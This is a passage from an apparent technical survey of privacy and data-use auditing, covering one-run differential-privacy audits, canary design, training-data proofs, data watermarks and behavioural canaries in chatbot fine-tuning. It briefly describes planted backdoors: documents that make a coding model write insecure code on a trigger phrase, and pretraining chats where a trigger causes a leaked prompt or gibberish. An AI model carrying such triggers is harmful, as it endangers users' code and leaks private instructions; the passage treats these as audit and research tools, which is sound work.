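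A severe behaviour can also produce a very small privacy bound. Suppose an auditor plants 100 documents to teach a coding model to write insecure programs whenever a certain phrase appears. All 500 models trained on the documents do this, and none of the 500 trained without them do. The backdoor is dangerous and its cause is beyond reasonable doubt, but the certified ε per document is only 4.54 / 100, or about 0.05. The figure of 4.54 describes the combined influence of the 100 documents, which is closer to what a developer investigating the backdoor wants to know.

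Neither figure measures harm. If the phrase made the model write its comments in capital letters, the same counts would give the same ε. A privacy audit can use a behaviour as its test, but it certifies how well that test distinguishes models trained with the planted records from models trained without them, expressed per record. To find out how dangerous the backdoor is, the auditor has to measure the behaviour itself, for example by comparing how often the two groups of models write insecure code when the phrase appears.

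## Auditing with a single training run

An auditor who trains many models gets only one yes-or-no result from each, and may need thousands of results. Steinke and colleagues get them all from one model. They create thousands of canaries and decide independently at random whether to include each one in the training data. The audit then takes little more computation than training the model once, which matters most for large models that are impractical to train thousands of times.

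### A coin toss for each canary

The procedure has five steps:

1. Prepare m canaries and toss a fair coin for each. Heads puts the canary in the training data, and tails keeps it out. The ordinary training data go in regardless.
2. Train the model once.
3. Give every canary a score, such as how much training reduced the model's error on it.
4. Rank the canaries by score. Guess "included" for those at the top and "excluded" for those at the bottom, and abstain on the rest.
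5. Compare the guesses with the coin tosses and count how many are correct.

The canaries left out of training are the control group, so the auditor doesn't need a second model. Abstaining from guesses about canaries with middling scores helps because those guesses are little better than chance, and wrong guesses weaken the result.

Differential privacy limits how often the guesses can be right. If training satisfies it with parameter ε, and δ is 0, each guess is correct with probability at most:

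p = e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

This is 50 percent when ε is 0, 73 percent when ε is 1, and 98.2 percent when ε is 4. The theorem that Steinke and colleagues proved extends the limit to the total. If the auditor makes r guesses, then for any number v:

P[at least v correct guesses] ≤ P[Binomial(r, p) ≥ v]

The right-hand side is the chance of at least v heads in r tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. If the auditor's count is implausibly high for that coin, the true ε must be larger. A positive δ adds at most 2mδ, and usually much less.

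The theorem agrees with the earlier formula based on the true and false positive rates. Suppose the auditor only guesses "included". About half the canaries were in the training data, so the share of correct guesses is about TPR / (TPR + FPR). Setting this share equal to p and solving for ε gives ln(TPR / FPR).

### Why group privacy does not apply

Two random selections from 5,000 canaries typically differ in about 2,500 of them, so an auditor who relied on group privacy would have to divide the bound by about 2,500. Steinke and colleagues avoid this division by analysing the canaries one at a time.

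Suppose the auditor has the trained model and also knows the coin tosses for canaries 1 to 6. Before the auditor looks at the model, the odds that canary 7 went in are even, because its coin was fair and the other tosses carry no information about it. By Bayes' rule, looking at the model multiplies those odds by:

P[this model | canary 7 in] / P[this model | canary 7 out]

Both probabilities assume the same tosses for canaries 1 to 6 and average over the later ones in the same way. They differ only in canary 7, so differential privacy caps their ratio at e^ε. Odds of e^ε to 1 correspond to a probability of e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is the limit p. The same argument applies to canary 8, whatever happened with the first seven, and repeating it for every canary gives the binomial distribution.

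The argument requires an independent coin flip for each canary. If one flip decided two canaries, learning whether one was included would reveal whether the other was, so the pair would have to count as a single item with a limit based on 2ε. An auditor who plants documents in batches can flip one coin per batch, but then has to divide the bound by the batch size to get a figure per document.

The theorem doesn't require the guesses to be independent, which matters because they all come from the same model. Earlier auditors also scored many canaries in each run, but their calculations relied on the guesses being independent.

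### Ninety correct guesses out of a hundred

Suppose an auditor makes 100 guesses and 90 are correct, with δ at 0. The best single estimate of p is 0.9, which gives:

ε ≈ ln(0.9 / 0.1) = ln 9 = 2.20

A lower bound has to allow for lucky guesses. The Clopper-Pearson lower limit for p at 95 percent confidence is 0.836, so:

ε ≥ ln(0.836 / 0.164) = 1.63

The audit contradicts a vendor's promise of an ε of 1.5, but not a promise of 2. With 900 correct guesses out of 1,000, the estimate would still be 2.20, but the lower bound would rise to about 2.02, which would contradict both promises.

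The number of guesses also limits the ε that an audit can certify. If all 100 guesses are correct, the bound is 3.49. Certifying an ε of 8 takes about 8,900 guesses without a mistake. This is demanding, but all the guesses can come from one model, whereas an audit that counts backdoored models would need thousands of them.

### The CIFAR-10 audit

Steinke and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier they trained on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD and 5,000 canaries. The auditor saw every update to the model and could insert gradients directly. Each canary's gradient was nonzero at only one coordinate, which no other canary used.

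For theoretical ε values of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the audit gave lower bounds of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. The canaries did little harm to the model's accuracy, which was 76 percent at an ε of 8, compared with 78 percent without an audit. However, Steinke and colleagues tried several numbers of guesses and reported the highest bound, so the real confidence is somewhat below the stated 95 percent.

Choosing how many canaries to plant is harder for an auditor who sees only the finished model, because guesses about too few canaries provide little statistical evidence, while the model lacks the capacity to memorise too many. Adding ordinary images to the training data also lowered the bound considerably, though it made no difference when the auditor saw every update. The finished model may leak less in this setting, or the attack may be too weak to detect the leak.

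The audit's lower bound can fall short of the true ε even in a simple idealised case. Suppose each of 100,000 canaries has a score of +1 if it was included in the training data and −1 if it was left out, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2. The true ε is 4.38 at a δ of 0.00001, but the best bound from the theorem is 2.68, which comes from 1,510 guesses with 1,439 correct. More guesses would weaken the bound by lowering the accuracy, as would fewer, because luck could then explain more of the result.

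The other cause of the shortfall is δ. With 100,000 canaries and a δ of 0.00001, differential privacy allows one complete exposure per run on average. An algorithm could concentrate these exposures so that one run in 20 exposed 20 canaries and the rest exposed none. A bound with 95 percent confidence has to allow for such a run. Adding Gaussian noise doesn't cluster exposures this way, but the theorem covers every private algorithm, including those that do.

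### Leaks that one run can miss

Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2026) proved in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* that even a perfect one-run auditor with unlimited canaries would miss some leaks. They illustrate this with three toy algorithms, none of which has a finite ε when δ is 0. A tight audit would therefore need nearly every guess to be right, but the best one-run auditor guesses little or no better than chance.

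The Name and Shame algorithm picks one record at random and publishes it. The auditor can be certain about that record but learns nothing about the others, so if they guess whether each of 100 records was included, they will be right 50.5 percent of the time on average. Abstaining on the others doesn't help, because a single guess is right half the time by luck and the auditor can't certify anything from it. For the same reason, a training method that badly exposed a few records and protected the rest could pass a one-run audit.

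The All or Nothing algorithm publishes the whole dataset with some small probability and otherwise publishes nothing. If that probability is 1 percent, 99 out of 100 one-run audits will find no leak. Any audit with only a few runs has this weakness, but an auditor who keeps rerunning the algorithm will eventually see it publish the dataset.

XOR outputs only whether its input contains an odd or even number of ones, which in an audit means whether an odd or even number of canaries went into the training data. Suppose there are three canaries, A, B and C, and the output is "odd". Then the training data contains only A, only B, only C, or all three. These four cases are equally likely and A is present in two of them, so the output doesn't help in guessing whether A was included. The same is true of B and C, and of each canary in any larger set.

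But someone who already knew B and C could work out A with certainty. Differential privacy guarantees protection even against such a person, so XOR is not private. A many-run auditor could easily detect this by keeping B and C fixed and changing only A, since the answer would flip every time. In a one-run audit, B and C are random too, and their effects hide the effect of A. The effect of one planted item on the measured outcome of another is called interference.

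Keinan and colleagues also proved that a one-run audit can be tight if and only if the number of canaries whose exposure is close to the worst case grows without limit as the auditor adds more canaries. An algorithm that processes every record separately meets this condition, but DP-SGD adds gradients together at every step, so its canaries can interfere with one another.

Giving each canary its own coordinate removes the interference but limits the number of canaries to the number of coordinates. Keinan and colleagues found that putting several canaries on each coordinate can improve the audit. In a small DP-SGD experiment with 1,000 coordinates and a theoretical ε of 2, the average bound was 0.49 with one canary per coordinate and 0.62 with eight. Beyond a certain point, the extra interference outweighed the benefit of having more canaries to choose from.

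Keinan and colleagues also tried telling the auditor the correct answer after each guess. If two canaries share a coordinate, the auditor sees only the noisy sum of their effects, but knowing whether one was included makes it easier to infer whether the other was. They proved that the bounds from this adaptive audit are still valid. In a one-step version of DP-SGD, the adaptive audit's bounds kept rising as they added canaries, while the ordinary audit's bounds fell once there were more than five canaries per coordinate.

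### Designing canaries that interfere less

An auditor who sees only the finished model can't assign coordinates and has to reduce interference by choosing what the canaries contain. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* treats every canary pixel as an adjustable setting of the training process. An optimiser trains a model, calculates how a small change to each pixel would have affected the auditor's ability to tell included from excluded canaries, and adjusts the pixels to improve it. The optimiser can use a small network without privacy protection, because the resulting canaries also work on larger networks trained with DP-SGD.

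This objective rewards detectable canaries but doesn't directly penalise interference. *Detectability without Interference*, from May 2026, adds such a penalty, based on a calculation for linear regression. Let x₁ and x₂ be the inputs of two canaries and X the matrix of ordinary training inputs. Adding the first canary to the training data changes the model's error on the second by an amount proportional to:

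x₁ᵀ (XᵀX)⁻¹ x₂

If this product is zero, the first canary has no effect on the second canary's score. For neural networks, the method similarly penalises pairs of canaries whose internal representations in the model overlap. It starts from training images that strongly affect their own scores but barely affect one another's.

These are the average results for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, with 15 audits for each entry:

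| Canaries | TPR at 5 percent FPR, without differential privacy | Lower bound on ε, DP-SGD at ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Mislabelled images | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Metagradient canaries | 0.15 | 0.86 |
| Low-interference canaries | 0.31 | 0.98 |

Without differential privacy, detection of ordinary images was no better than chance, and the low-interference canaries did best. Much of their advantage came from the penalty, which cut measured interference about tenfold and raised the TPR from 0.11 to 0.31. Using the same random cropping and flipping of images in the optimiser as in the audited model's training also helped. Without this match, the TPR was 0.21.

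With DP-SGD, the advantage of low-interference canaries over metagradient canaries is too small to count as an improvement. The bounds varied by 0.3 to 0.4 from audit to audit, and at a theoretical ε of 4 the metagradient canaries had the higher average, 0.38 compared with 0.21. The low-interference canaries are clearly faster to design, though, taking 1.2 hours compared with 96 to 120 for the metagradient method.

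### Getting more from the same scores

Other improvements change the statistics rather than the canaries. Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri proposed f-DP auditing, in which the auditor pairs the canaries and trains on one from each pair. The auditor then guesses which canary in each pair was in the training data, abstaining when the two scores are close.

The method also replaces the usual straight-line limit on the true positive rate (TPR), e^ε · FPR + δ, with a limit from f-DP, which can be a curve that gives the highest possible TPR at every FPR. The curve for Gaussian noise is stricter than the line at most points. For each candidate ε, the auditor uses the corresponding curve to calculate an upper limit on the probability of getting at least as many correct guesses as were observed. If that limit is below 5 percent, the auditor rejects the candidate, and the largest rejected ε is the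 lower bound. Converting the result back into an ε requires assuming that the algorithm's true curve has roughly the same shape as the candidate curves.

*Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, June 2026) uses scores directly instead of turning them into guesses. A guess records only which side of a threshold a score falls on, so a score far above the threshold counts the same as one just above it. In the paper's setting, the auditor sees every update.

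A canary's score in this setting is a sum over T training steps, divided by √T. At each step, an included canary takes part with probability q and contributes an amount C, and DP-SGD adds noise with standard deviation σ. The scores therefore have these means and variances:

excluded canaries: mean 0, variance σ²

included canaries: mean √T · q · C, variance σ² + q(1 − q)C²

The excluded scores follow a Gaussian distribution exactly, and the included scores follow one approximately because they are sums of many small independent terms. Agrawal and colleagues trained for 2,500 steps with q at 0.0819, C at 1 and σ at 2.62. By these formulas, the average included score is about 4.1, or roughly 1.6 standard deviations above the excluded average. The auditor estimates both means and both variances from the observed scores, constructs a 95 percent confidence region for the true values, and reports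 the smallest ε in that region.

To see whether tighter bounds would catch more mistakes, Agrawal and colleagues put three errors into DP-SGD, one at a time. The software claimed an ε of 8 every time. These are the lower bounds from the three methods:

| Version of DP-SGD | True ε | Original one-run audit | f-DP audit | Gaussian scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.00 | 3.33 | 4.70 | 6.65 |
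| Half the necessary noise | 21.98 | 5.54 | 9.40 | 15.84 |
| Twice the planned training steps | 12.12 | 4.32 | 6.65 | 9.78 |
| Twice the stated sampling rate | 18.88 | 5.53 | 9.37 | 16.16 |

An audit exposes a mistake when its bound exceeds 8. The original method caught none of the three mistakes, f-DP auditing caught two, and the Gaussian method caught all three. With 100 canaries, the Gaussian method also gave a tighter bound than the other methods did with almost 2,500.

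Its confidence level depends on the assumptions that the ordinary training data has no effect in the direction of a canary's gradient and that this gradient always reaches the clipping length. The original audit doesn't need either assumption. Agrawal and colleagues compared the real scores of excluded canaries with the distribution that follows from these assumptions, and found a close match except in the extreme tails, where they had few observations.

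The tails matter here because an ε at a δ of 0.00001 depends on outcomes too rare to appear reliably among 5,000 scores. Agrawal and colleagues estimate mathematically that treating the included scores as Gaussian introduces an error more than 400 times smaller than δ. This is reassuring if the software adds Gaussian noise, but a bug that changed the shape of the noise could still make the bound wrong. The three bugs they tested all left the shape roughly Gaussian.

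### The remaining gap

When the auditor can see every update, one-run audits now largely match audits that use multiple runs. At a theoretical ε of 8, the Gaussian method's bound of 6.65 is higher than the 5.80 that Nasr, Hayes and colleagues obtained on CIFAR-10 from two training runs, even before correcting for how they chose their threshold. Both figures rely on a Gaussian assumption. The original one-run audit, which does not, reaches less than half the theoretical value.

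One-run audits of finished models are still well behind many-run audits. *Detectability without Interference* compares the two directly on CIFAR-10 without differential privacy. At an FPR of 5 percent, a many-run audit with one optimised canary and 1,288 training runs had a TPR of 0.72, while a one-run audit with 1,000 low-interference canaries had a TPR of 0.31. Before correction for sampling error, these rates imply an ε of at least 2.67 and 1.82, respectively. The many-run audit took about 170 GPU hours, including the design of the canary, and the one-run audit took about 1.3.

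The many-run rate is how often an auditor can detect one especially revealing canary across many models, while the one-run rate is the share of 1,000 canaries an auditor can detect in one model. An individually optimised canary should leak more than the average canary in a large set, so some of the gap between the rates would remain even if the canaries in the one-run audit didn't interfere with one another.

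In the comparison of canaries, the best one-run audit of DP-SGD gave a lower bound on ε of 0.98, where the theoretical ε was 10. Many-run audits of finished CIFAR-10 models have given a bound of about 1.6 at a theoretical ε of 8, and 4.96 at a theoretical ε of 10 with specially chosen starting weights, though these audits were on different networks.

A single audit may also, by chance, detect less leakage than average. Over 15 audits without differential privacy, the TPR of the low-interference canaries averaged 0.31 but was only 0.17 in the worst case. The corresponding values of ε, before correction, are 1.82 and 1.22.

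## Proving from outside that data were used in training

In a one-run audit, someone, usually the developer, must decide by coin toss which examples go into the training data. A newspaper that suspects a company of training on its articles can't do this. It has only the finished model, doesn't know what else the company trained on, and may have to convince a judge. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) call the evidence it needs a "training data proof". They argue that ordinary membership inference can't provide one, because nobody knows how often the test would give a positive result for a model that wasn't trained on the articles.

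### The missing false positive rate

Suppose a company's model predicts one of a newspaper's articles unusually well. The false positive rate is the probability that the model would predict the article this well if the company had trained it the same way without the article. Measuring that rate would take many models trained without the article, and the newspaper has none.

The usual substitute is to test the same model on articles published after the company stopped collecting data. These can't have been in the training set, so if the model predicts few of them well, the test looks reliable. But newer articles mention newer events, and a model may predict older ones better whether or not it trained on them. Comparing articles from just before and just after the cutoff date reduces this difference. The proof then covers only articles from those few weeks, and the company may have last copied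 the newspaper's site long before then.

Even closely matched comparison articles can't show how models trained without a particular article would behave on it. In an extreme example from Zhang and colleagues, half of all models trained without the article predict it perfectly by luck, while no model predicts any of the comparison articles well. A newspaper that treated perfect prediction as proof would wrongly accuse half of the developers who hadn't trained on the article, yet it would estimate a false positive rate of zero from the comparison articles.

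Other researchers have suggested using unpublished drafts as the comparison. Drafts tend to be less polished than the final version. Publication also changes the rest of the training data, which biases the comparison even if the published version was chosen at random. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter", and a developer removed every excerpt of the books from its training data but kept Wikipedia. The model would still predict the books better with the name "Harry Potter" in them than with "Leo Osborne", because the web is full of writing about Harry Potter.

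### A random draw before publication

The newspaper can avoid these problems if it acts before the company collects the data. It draws a nine-digit number at random and hides it in the code of its web pages, where readers won't see it. Later it ranks all n possible numbers by how well the model predicts them, and accuses the company only if its own number is among the top k. Then:

FPR ≤ k / n

If a model's training didn't depend on the planted number, the chance that the number ranks in the model's top k is at most k/n, because at most k of the n possible numbers can be there and the newspaper was equally likely to draw any of them. This holds for every such model, so the newspaper doesn't need to know anything about how the company trains. For a false positive rate of 1 percent, the number has to rank in the top 10 million of the billion possibilities. The newspaper can also compare its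 number with 999 fresh random ones instead of ranking all billion. If the planted number ranks above all 999, the false positive rate is 1 in 1,000, which corresponds to an exposure of about 10.

The planted number must also be useless to anyone else. If another site copies the articles with their hidden code, and the company trains only on those copies, the number will still rank high. The test would then correctly show that the number was in the training data, but it would not show that the company took it from the newspaper.

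Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, built a test for whether a whole collection of documents was used in training. They added the same random string to many documents and trained small models on them. The evidence grew stronger as the number of documents carrying the string rose to about 200, then levelled off. They also tried an invisible mark, which replaces letters with near-identical Unicode characters. When several owners marked their collections this way, each mark became weaker evidence, because most of the altered spellings of common words then appeared somewhere in the training data. Random strings interfered little with one another.

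Wei and colleagues tested BLOOM-176B, a large model whose training data are mostly public. The data contain many hashes, which are strings of random-looking characters that programs compute from files or text. The researchers could reliably detect that a hash was in the training data once it occurred more than about 90 times, although one 128-character hash gave very strong evidence after only 12 occurrences. A newspaper might therefore detect training on its articles by repeating the same number across hundreds of them, but it would probably learn nothing by putting a different number in each.

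Zhang and colleagues also accept verbatim extraction as proof, where a short prompt makes a model produce a long passage of an article word for word. The false positive rate is roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. Nobody can count those continuations exactly, but there are vastly many when the passage is long and unusual, which tends to make the rate very low.

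A benchmark's canary string can provide the same kind of evidence if a model outputs it. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, uses a 28-character token drawn from a 16-symbol alphabet, which random text would almost never contain. A match shows that text from the benchmark reached the model, either in training or in a prompt. It doesn't show that the model memorised the answers, and a model trained on paraphrased questions would produce no match. The benchmark's leaderboard calls the token "a tripwire, not a contamination test".

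The detection rates in *SIGIL* (Weinberg, 2026) have much weaker support because they come from 36,000 simulated trials, with log-probabilities drawn from assumed bell curves and no trained models. The paper proposes hiding rare words, odd phrases and code comments in documents, and reports good detection with a controlled false positive rate. Its test also compares the planted phrases with "matched" controls instead of alternatives from the same random draw, so a real model might assign higher probability to the planted phrases without having trained on them.

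### A trigger in the document and a habit in the reply

These tests mostly look for text that a model has memorised, but reinforcement learning fine-tuning leaves less memorised text to find. In this kind of training, a reward model learns to predict people's ratings of replies, and the developer then adjusts the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. This mainly changes how the chatbot responds. *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026), a paper from Google, plants a habit instead of a secret and tests whether the chatbot picks it up.

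Their test concerns a promise that many providers make to business customers. The chatbot may read a customer's document to answer a question, but the company won't train on it. Each interaction consists of a document d, a query q, a reply y and feedback f. The paper compares two training regimes:

- A compliant provider trains on (q, y, f) and discards the document.
- A violating provider trains on (d, q, y, f).

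The auditor poses as a customer and uploads documents, some of which contain a trigger, a line such as "[Protocol Marker: X]" with a random code in place of X. In the accompanying query, the auditor instructs the model to insert a certain string near the start of its answer if the document contains the trigger. The string may be a row of emojis, repeated punctuation or meaningless capitals such as ZXYPRKLMQST. When the trigger is present, the auditor gives slightly better ratings to replies with the string. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues changed the chance of a good rating by at most about 10 percentage points and kept average ratings similar for documents with and without the trigger.

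If the company trains on the documents, the reward model can learn to prefer the string when a document has the marker, and the chatbot may acquire some of that preference. To check, the auditor gives the finished chatbot new documents with and without the marker, this time leaving the instruction out of the query. The amplification score is the average, over these documents, of:

log p(string | document with marker, query, start of reply) − log p(string | same document without marker, query, start of reply)

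A score of 0 means the marker makes no difference on average. A score of 0.08 means the marker makes the string about 8 percent more likely, an effect far too small to notice by reading replies.

### What the trained models showed

Chen and colleagues used two tasks, answering questions about documents (RepliQA) and summarising meetings (QMSum). For each task they trained 100 models, or policies in the language of reinforcement learning, with 50 in each regime and canaries in 1 percent of the interactions. They also tried an ordinary text canary, a random string of ten tokens in the document, with 30 policies per regime. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen violating policy scores higher than a randomly chosen compliant one, so 0.5 is chance. The brackets give 90 percent intervals:

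| Canary and task | AUROC | TPR at 10 percent FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural, RepliQA | 0.756 (0.665 to 0.842) | 67% (33% to 77%) |
| Behavioural, QMSum | 0.762 (0.682 to 0.844) | 60% (43% to 71%) |
| Text, RepliQA | 0.537 (0.412 to 0.658) | 10% (3% to 37%) |

The behavioural canary clearly carries information about the regime, and the text canary does no better than chance. But the 67 percent detection rate is imprecise because its threshold depends on the five highest-scoring compliant policies out of 50. The true rate could plausibly be half as high.

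On RepliQA, two-thirds of the violating policies scored above nearly all the compliant ones. The overall AUROC was 0.756, so the remaining third must have scored no higher than compliant policies on average. A provider could therefore train on customers' documents and still pass the audit.

A positive result is less reliable when violations are rare. Half the policies in the experiment were violating, and at the 10 percent threshold 87 percent of accusations on RepliQA were correct. If only one provider in 20 broke its promise, about 26 percent of the same test's accusations would be correct.

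Most of the planted preference disappeared between the reward model and the chatbot. On RepliQA, the marker raised the reward model's score for replies with the string by 0.48, while the chatbot's amplification score was about 0.08. On QMSum the figures were 0.53 and 0.12. Chen and colleagues conclude that 17 to 23 percent of the signal reached the chatbot. These percentages are only rough because they compare a reward with a difference in log-probability. The effect was weaker with canaries in 0.5 percent of interactions and close to zero at 0.1 percent.

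The natural logarithm of the ratio of 67 percent to 10 percent is 1.9, but this is not a lower bound on the ε of any record. The two regimes differ in whether the provider used any documents, while neighbouring datasets differ by only one record. A positive result is evidence about the provider's whole training pipeline, and a hospital can't use it to determine whether the provider trained on one particular patient's letter.

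### From simulated providers to real ones

The researchers acted as both auditor and provider, using simulated ratings and small open models such as Gemma-2B. A real auditor would need access to log-probabilities, which some commercial interfaces offer but could withdraw. An interface that lists only the most likely next tokens wouldn't be enough, because the planted string is very unlikely even after training. The auditor could instead sample replies and count how often the string appears, but detecting such a small effect this way would take an enormous number of queries.

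The canaries also have to survive the provider's filters. In the experiments, canaries made up 1 percent of the data after filtering. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, used about 31,000 interactions for this stage of training, so 1 percent would be about 310. Chen and colleagues consider this feasible for a determined auditor and argue that their canaries look enough like ordinary text to escape removal. Their argument is least convincing for the strings of meaningless capitals, which gave the strongest signal but would be easy for a filter to spot. The experiments didn't test filtering or dilution by large amounts of conflicting feedback.

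The hardest assumption to replace is that the auditor has a comparison group. The 10 percent false positive rate comes from compliant policies the researchers trained themselves. An outside auditor has no compliant version of a company's chatbot, which is the problem Zhang and colleagues identified.

Drawing the string at random and ranking it against alternatives wouldn't fully solve this. A compliant provider trains on the auditor's queries and replies, which contain the string, so the string could rank high without any violation. The instruction in the query also names the marker. For the rank test to be sound, the random draw would have to determine something that appears only in the documents.

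### A planted mistake as a test of robustness

The wrong-label test in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* also uses a model's behaviour to measure a canary's effect, but its auditor works inside the training process. The test gave wrong labels to 1 percent of the CIFAR-10 images and used a standard defence called adversarial training. The model learned 67 percent of the wrong labels. Attacks that changed each pixel by at most 8/255 of the brightness range changed the model's prediction on 91 percent of the images whose wrong labels it had learned. The same size of attack succeeded on only 37 percent of the ordinary test images that the model had classified correctly.

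The paper takes this gap as a sign that standard tests miss serious weaknesses, but some of the gap follows from the design. The attack on a canary pushes the image back towards the label of similar images, which is probably easier than pushing an ordinary image away from that label. The auditors also used a reference model to choose images likely to be near a decision boundary, and paired each with the most plausible wrong label. With random images and random wrong labels, the model learned just 3 percent of the planted mistakes. All the experiments used a single random seed.

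A fairer comparison would be to select candidates in the same way, relabel a random half of them, and attack both halves. Without this control, the audit can't show how much of the weakness it finds comes from the planted labels.

The paper also audited defences that certify a radius around each image within which the prediction can't change. For one defence, the average certified radius was 0.06 for canaries and 0.45 for ordinary images. No attack succeeded within a certified radius, so the audit didn't refute any certificate.

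### Random strings that nobody planted

An auditor who arrives after training can't plant canaries, but the data may already contain random strings. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) uses hashes, shortened web addresses and cryptocurrency addresses, which are common in code and online discussions. Because the format of each kind is known, the auditor can generate as many equally likely alternatives as needed and test whether the model favours the real string.

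These identifiers can serve as canaries in a privacy audit. If the auditor mixes a real identifier with c − 1 generated ones, and δ is 0, differential privacy limits the probability of picking the real one to:

e^ε / (c − 1 + e^ε)

With two candidates, this is the limit from the one-run theorem. With more candidates, a guess is less likely to be correct by luck. Rossi and colleagues used 197 identifiers from code on GitHub. If an auditor guessed all 197 correctly, the highest lower bound on ε at 95 percent confidence would be 4.18 with two candidates per identifier and 7.61 with 32. (These values are for replacing a record, not adding or removing one.) When the team fine-tuned small models on the identifiers with DP-SGD, more candidates improved the bounds at large ε, but fewer worked better at small ε, where the real identifier is hard to pick out.

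The same identifiers can help show that a developer used a dataset. For each of 100 real identifiers in a dataset, the team generated 127 alternatives and checked whether the real ones ranked unusually high or low. They tested three Pythia models and one OLMo model, whose training data are public. All 31 tests on data the models had been trained on gave p-values below 0.01. The seven tests on other data gave p-values between 0.07 and 0.96, so there were no false positives. Seven tests are too few to establish a false positive rate of 1 percent, so the main reason to trust the method is that the identifiers are random.

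That randomness is easy to spoil. The test produced false positives when the generated strings differed from the real ones in small ways, such as using capitals instead of lower-case letters. Rossi and colleagues also extend the method to school mathematics problems by changing the numbers in them, but people don't choose numbers uniformly at random, so a model might favour the original problems without having seen them. A hash may also appear in many places. The hash of an empty string, which Wei and colleagues mention, turns up in error messages and code, so a model could recognise it without having trained on any particular website.

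### An audit with no random draw at all

Most records contain no random identifier. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, first posted in May 2026) proposes a method for these cases. The auditor needs some records known to be in the training data and others known not to be. The method measures how much the model leaks about records whose use is already established, so it can't prove that a developer used a record.

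The paper compares ordinary privacy audits to randomised drug trials, in which chance decides who gets the drug. A zero-run audit is more like an observational study, in which patients who took the drug may have been healthier to begin with, a problem called confounding. Suppose the known training records are books published before 2020, and the comparison records are books published after 2023. Anyone can tell the groups apart by their subjects and vocabulary, so an uncorrected audit would report leakage even for a program that ignores its training data and always gives the same output.

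The correction uses a propensity score, which is the probability that a record was in the training data, judged from the record alone. A separate classifier, with no access to the audited model, estimates it. By Bayes' rule, the evidence then splits in two:

log-odds of inclusion given record and model = log-odds given record alone + evidence from the model

If training satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε and δ = 0, the last term can't exceed ε. The simplest correction subtracts the largest log-odds that any record has without the model. If the propensity scores range from 0.2 to 0.8, it subtracts ln 4, or about 1.39, even when most scores are close to 0.5.

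A less wasteful correction treats each record separately and randomly discards some of the correct guesses. In one version, a correct guess always counts if the record's propensity score is 0.5, counts a quarter of the time if the score is 0.8, and counts about 1 percent of the time if it is 0.99. Guesses that were easy to make without the model therefore contribute little to the result.

Cebere and colleagues tested this on a small GPT-2 model that they fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, with passages from another GPT-2 model as the comparison group. They report μ, the distance between two bell curves in standard deviations, as in the Gaussian audits of DP-SGD. The corrected column gives the range across six propensity classifiers:

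| Passes over the training data | Lower bound on μ, uncorrected | Lower bound on μ, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0.73 | 0.17 to 0.21 |
| 75 | 1.40 | 0.50 to 0.58 |
| 150 | 1.86 | 0.67 to 0.76 |

At a false positive rate of 5 percent, a μ of 1.86 corresponds to a true positive rate of about 58 percent, and a μ of 0.67 to about 16 percent. Without the correction, an auditor would have greatly overstated what the experiment could establish. The corrected bounds still rise as the model trains longer. The two groups of passages stayed the same throughout, so this rise is consistent with the model memorising more.

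The corrected bounds are valid only if the classifiers don't underestimate how easily the two groups can be told apart. If all six miss a difference that the audited model picks up, the audit will wrongly count it as leakage, and agreement among the classifiers doesn't rule this out. Cebere and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify propensity scores in general. They recommend publishing the classifier so that sceptics can try to build a better one and refute the result.

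Even when the two groups match well overall, an audit can miss leakage if records in one closely resemble records in the other. In a collection of wildlife photographs, consecutive frames often show the same animal, so a held-out picture may be almost identical to one in the training data. The model then responds similarly to both, and the audit can find little leakage even if the model has memorised the animal.

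When the groups have too little in common, no correction can make the audit informative. Cebere and colleagues compared emails from Enron, which were in the training data of the Pythia models, with a collection of spam that was not. The classifiers separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 0.98. An uncorrected audit would have indicated strong leakage, but the corrected lower bound on leakage was zero.

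## Many data experiments in one pretraining run

Researchers who train a model themselves can decide in advance what data to plant and what to hold back, so they don't have to look for a fair comparison group afterwards. But pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text, is so expensive that researchers have usually run one data experiment per training run. Bordt and Pawelczyk conducted ten experiments in a single run.

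The researchers retrained OLMo-2-1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) with about 1.5 billion parameters, on 210 billion tokens. The experiments changed 3.7 billion of those tokens, or 1.8 percent. The starting weights and the order of the other data matched AI2's original run, so an early version of AI2's model could be the control. Training took 15 days on eight GPUs. They also trained models with 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters.

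The experiments had little effect on the model's general ability. The model scored 55.15 percent on 10,000 held-back benchmark questions, and the control scored 55.51 percent.

### Behaviours, facts and strings

Eight of the ten experiments have results, and they measure different kinds of trace:

| Experiment | Change to training | Outcome measured | Kind of trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical reasoning | 500,000 synthetic school maths problems | Accuracy on new problems | Behaviour |
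| Backdoors | Chats in which a trigger leads to a leaked prompt or gibberish | Replies with and without the trigger | Behaviour |
| Knowledge acquisition | Paraphrased texts about fictional subjects | Answers to questions about them | Learned fact |
| Benchmark contamination | Test questions with their answers | Accuracy on those questions | Memorised answer |
| Canary types | Dialogues ending in rare, unlikely or random tokens | Membership inference | Memorised string |
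| Verbatim completion | Removal of 1,000 passages | Word-for-word completion | Memorised string |
| Forgetting | Replacement of whole batches | Prediction error on the new batches | Memorised text |
| Watermarks | Random noise added to the model's input | Match between the noise and the gradient | Statistical trace |

The other two experiments inserted news articles and extra text from the usual sources, and Bordt and Pawelczyk report no results for them.

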